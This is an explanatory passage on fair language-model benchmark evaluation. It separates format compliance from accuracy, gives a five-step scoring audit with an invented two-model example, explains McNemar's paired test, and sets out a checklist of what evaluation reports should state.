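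The opposing view is that a mathematics score should measure mathematical ability. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. They found that 21.1 percent of the benchmarks used structured formats such as JSON for at least some answers. They recommend testing format-following separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting error doesn't count as a failure at the task. They also recommend checking automatic parsers for bias.

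The case for counting format errors is persuasive only when someone needs the format, and no application needs an answer that ends with "I hope it is correct." Even when software needs JSON, a developer can often fix the format with a tolerant parser, a retry or constrained decoding, none of which can correct wrong mathematics.

Accuracy and format compliance can vary independently, so it helps to report them as separate scores. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports format compliance in a separate table, measured before a second program recovers badly formatted answers. For one type of output, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model broke the format in 65 percent of cases and a 122-billion-parameter one in 42 percent, while Gemma 4 always followed it. These differences in compliance bore no relation to the quality of the answers.

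Separate scores also help when comparing a model before and after training. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 before training, although spot checks found correct reasoning. The model did not reliably end its responses with the answer line that most of the tasks required. Learning only to write this line would have looked like a large gain in skill, so the researchers re-scored the untrained model with a more tolerant language-model grader.

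Measuring compliance only on questions that a model can answer makes models of different ability easier to compare. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tells models to depart from the usual correct answer and counts how often they give that answer anyway. A model that can't find the usual answer would appear to comply. The study therefore calculates each model's failure rate only over questions that the model answered correctly under the ordinary instruction.

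Reporting two scores lets an evaluator emphasise whichever one favours a preferred model. Munjal and colleagues point out the same risk for graders. The evaluator should therefore name the main score before running the models. For a mathematics benchmark, this should be the accuracy of answers in any clear form, with format compliance reported beside it. For a test of software output, it should be the strict score.

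### An audit in five steps

An evaluator can check a comparison in the following order, starting with the cheapest tests.

1. **Count misses and truncated replies for each model.** An average over all models can hide a failure in one. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a regular expression missed 97.6 percent of EuroLLM-1.7B's answers on ARC-Challenge and practically none from the 9B version. Verma checks truncation first, since a generation cap that is too low means running the model again.

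2. **Score the same replies strictly and leniently.** The frozen-reply test described earlier isolates the scoring rule. A similar gain for every model is less worrying than a large gain for one.

3. **Read rejected and accepted replies by hand.** The readers should not know which model wrote a reply, and they need a written rule for unclear answers. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, likewise recommends checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

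4. **Repeat the comparison with several prompt wordings.** The same guidance recommends identical scoring criteria and graders for every model, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do. If models receive different prompts, each should get a similar amount of tuning.

5. **Run a paired test on the corrected marks.** This estimates whether the remaining difference could be due to the choice of questions.

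Suppose that two invented models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 numerical questions, and that people read all 2,000 replies.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that reached the generation cap | 4 | 5 |
| Misses under the strict rule | 82 | 11 |
| Correct, strict | 700 | 730 |
| Correct, lenient | 761 | 735 |
| False rejections by the strict rule | 70 | 6 |
| False acceptances by the strict rule | 0 | 0 |
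| Correct after reading | 770 | 736 |

Model B leads by 30 questions under the strict rule, but Model A leads by 34 after a reading of the replies. Truncation cannot explain the reversal, because it affected only a few replies from each model. The first warning that format is distorting the comparison is A's miss rate of 8.2 percent, against 1.1 percent for B. The second is that lenient scoring adds 61 correct answers for A and only five for B. Reading the replies adds nine more for A and one more for B, all of which the lenient rule had also rejected.

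The strict rule accepted 700 of A's 770 correct answers, or 91 percent, and 730 of B's 736, or 99 percent. Applying one average correction to both models would have left B ahead.

Reading a sample takes less time but leaves some uncertainty. If the evaluator read 100 of A's 300 rejected replies and found 23 false rejections, the estimate for all 300 would be 69, give or take about 20. If the evaluator found no false acceptances in 100 accepted replies, the true rate could still be up to about 3 percent, or 21 of A's 700. When the corrected totals are close, the evaluator should read more replies before ranking the models.

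Testing a new prompt wording requires collecting new replies from the models. Suppose that model A leads model B by 34 questions with the first wording, 21 with the second and 8 with the third. The order is the same each time, but reporting only the first result would overstate A's lead. If B led with one of the wordings, the report should give all three results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends calling a ranking protocol-sensitive if it reverses under reasonable evaluation choices, instead of publishing one order as definitive.

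### McNemar's test

Both models answered the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question. The example needs one more invented detail, how often both models answered the same question correctly.

| Questions | Strict marks | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 620 | 674 |
| Only A right | 80 | 96 |
| Only B right | 110 | 62 |
| Neither right | 190 | 168 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. The rest can't show which model is better. If the two models were equally accurate, each of these split questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. With b for the questions that only A got right and c for those that only B got right, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula as

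**χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)**

The 1 is a correction for approximating whole counts with a smooth curve. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

For the strict marks, b is 80 and c is 110, so χ² = 29² / 190 = 4.43. The p-value is about 0.035, so two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much about 3.5 percent of the time. After the reading, b is 96 and c is 62, so χ² = 33² / 158 = 6.89 and p is about 0.009.

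The strict result is significant in favour of B, and the corrected result is significant in favour of A. A significance test assumes that the marks are right, so it can't detect a format error. The evaluator should therefore correct the marks before running the test.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, explains that pairing controls for the difficulty of each item. If A and B had answered two separate sets of 1,000 questions, strict totals of 700 and 730 would give a p-value of about 0.14. The result also depends on the number of split questions. With the same lead of 30 but 400 split questions, χ² would be 2.10 and p about 0.15.

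When there are few split questions, an exact version of the test is safer. It calculates the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as b and c. For example, if only A were right on eight questions and only B on two, the two-sided p-value would be 0.11.

Small differences in score are often not statistically significant. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1 percent on 268 research questions and Gemini Flash scored 18.4 percent, with a p-value of 0.243. This result doesn't show that one model is better than the other, though the two may still differ.

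Reporting b and c gives readers information that the p-value doesn't. *IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify people, places or events from indirect descriptions, lists both for its main comparisons. With solved examples added to its prompt, GPT-4o correctly answered 400 questions it had previously missed, but missed 120 it had previously answered correctly. Readers who saw only the net gain of 280 would not know about those 120 losses.

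The test also assumes that the questions are independent. When a benchmark includes ten versions of one problem with different numbers, as the environmental-science benchmark described earlier does, a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Treating them as ten separate questions makes the p-value too small, so the evaluator should compare results by template.

### What a report must state

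Reporting practice is still uneven. Only 16.0 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft US guidance in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". To reproduce a score and judge a comparison, a reader needs at least the following:

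- **Questions:** the benchmark's version, the questions used, and any removed or corrected reference answers.
- **Model:** the exact version, numerical precision, chat template, system message and thinking mode. The software that runs the model matters too. Verma cites a survey in which changing only this software moved one model's GSM8K accuracy by up to 16.6 points.
- **Prompt:** the full text, including the format and grounding instructions, and the solved examples in order. In one of Verma's tests, reordering the same five examples moved Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy between 35.8 and 69.8 percent.
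- **Generation:** the cap, the share of replies that reached it, typical and long reply lengths, the stopping rules, the sampling settings and the number of runs.
- **Scoring:** the code and settings of the extractor and matcher, including the treatment of units, rounding, several answers and missing answers. If a language model extracts or grades answers, the report needs its version and full prompt.
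- **Errors:** each model's miss rate, strict and lenient scores, and the false rejections and false acceptances found by hand, with the number of replies read.
- **Comparison:** the number of questions that only one model got right, for each pair compared, the test used, and the results for every prompt wording tried.

The evaluator should also publish the original replies and the mark for each question, because a rerun may not produce the same text. MedVision warns that even its rereading model gives different output on identical hardware with random sampling turned off, so it treats the saved output as the record. The Ukrainian grammar study released its raw scores for every item and all 19 models, so others can recompute its tables without running a model. Readers who disagree with a scoring rule can apply their own to the saved replies and see whether the models' ranking changes.
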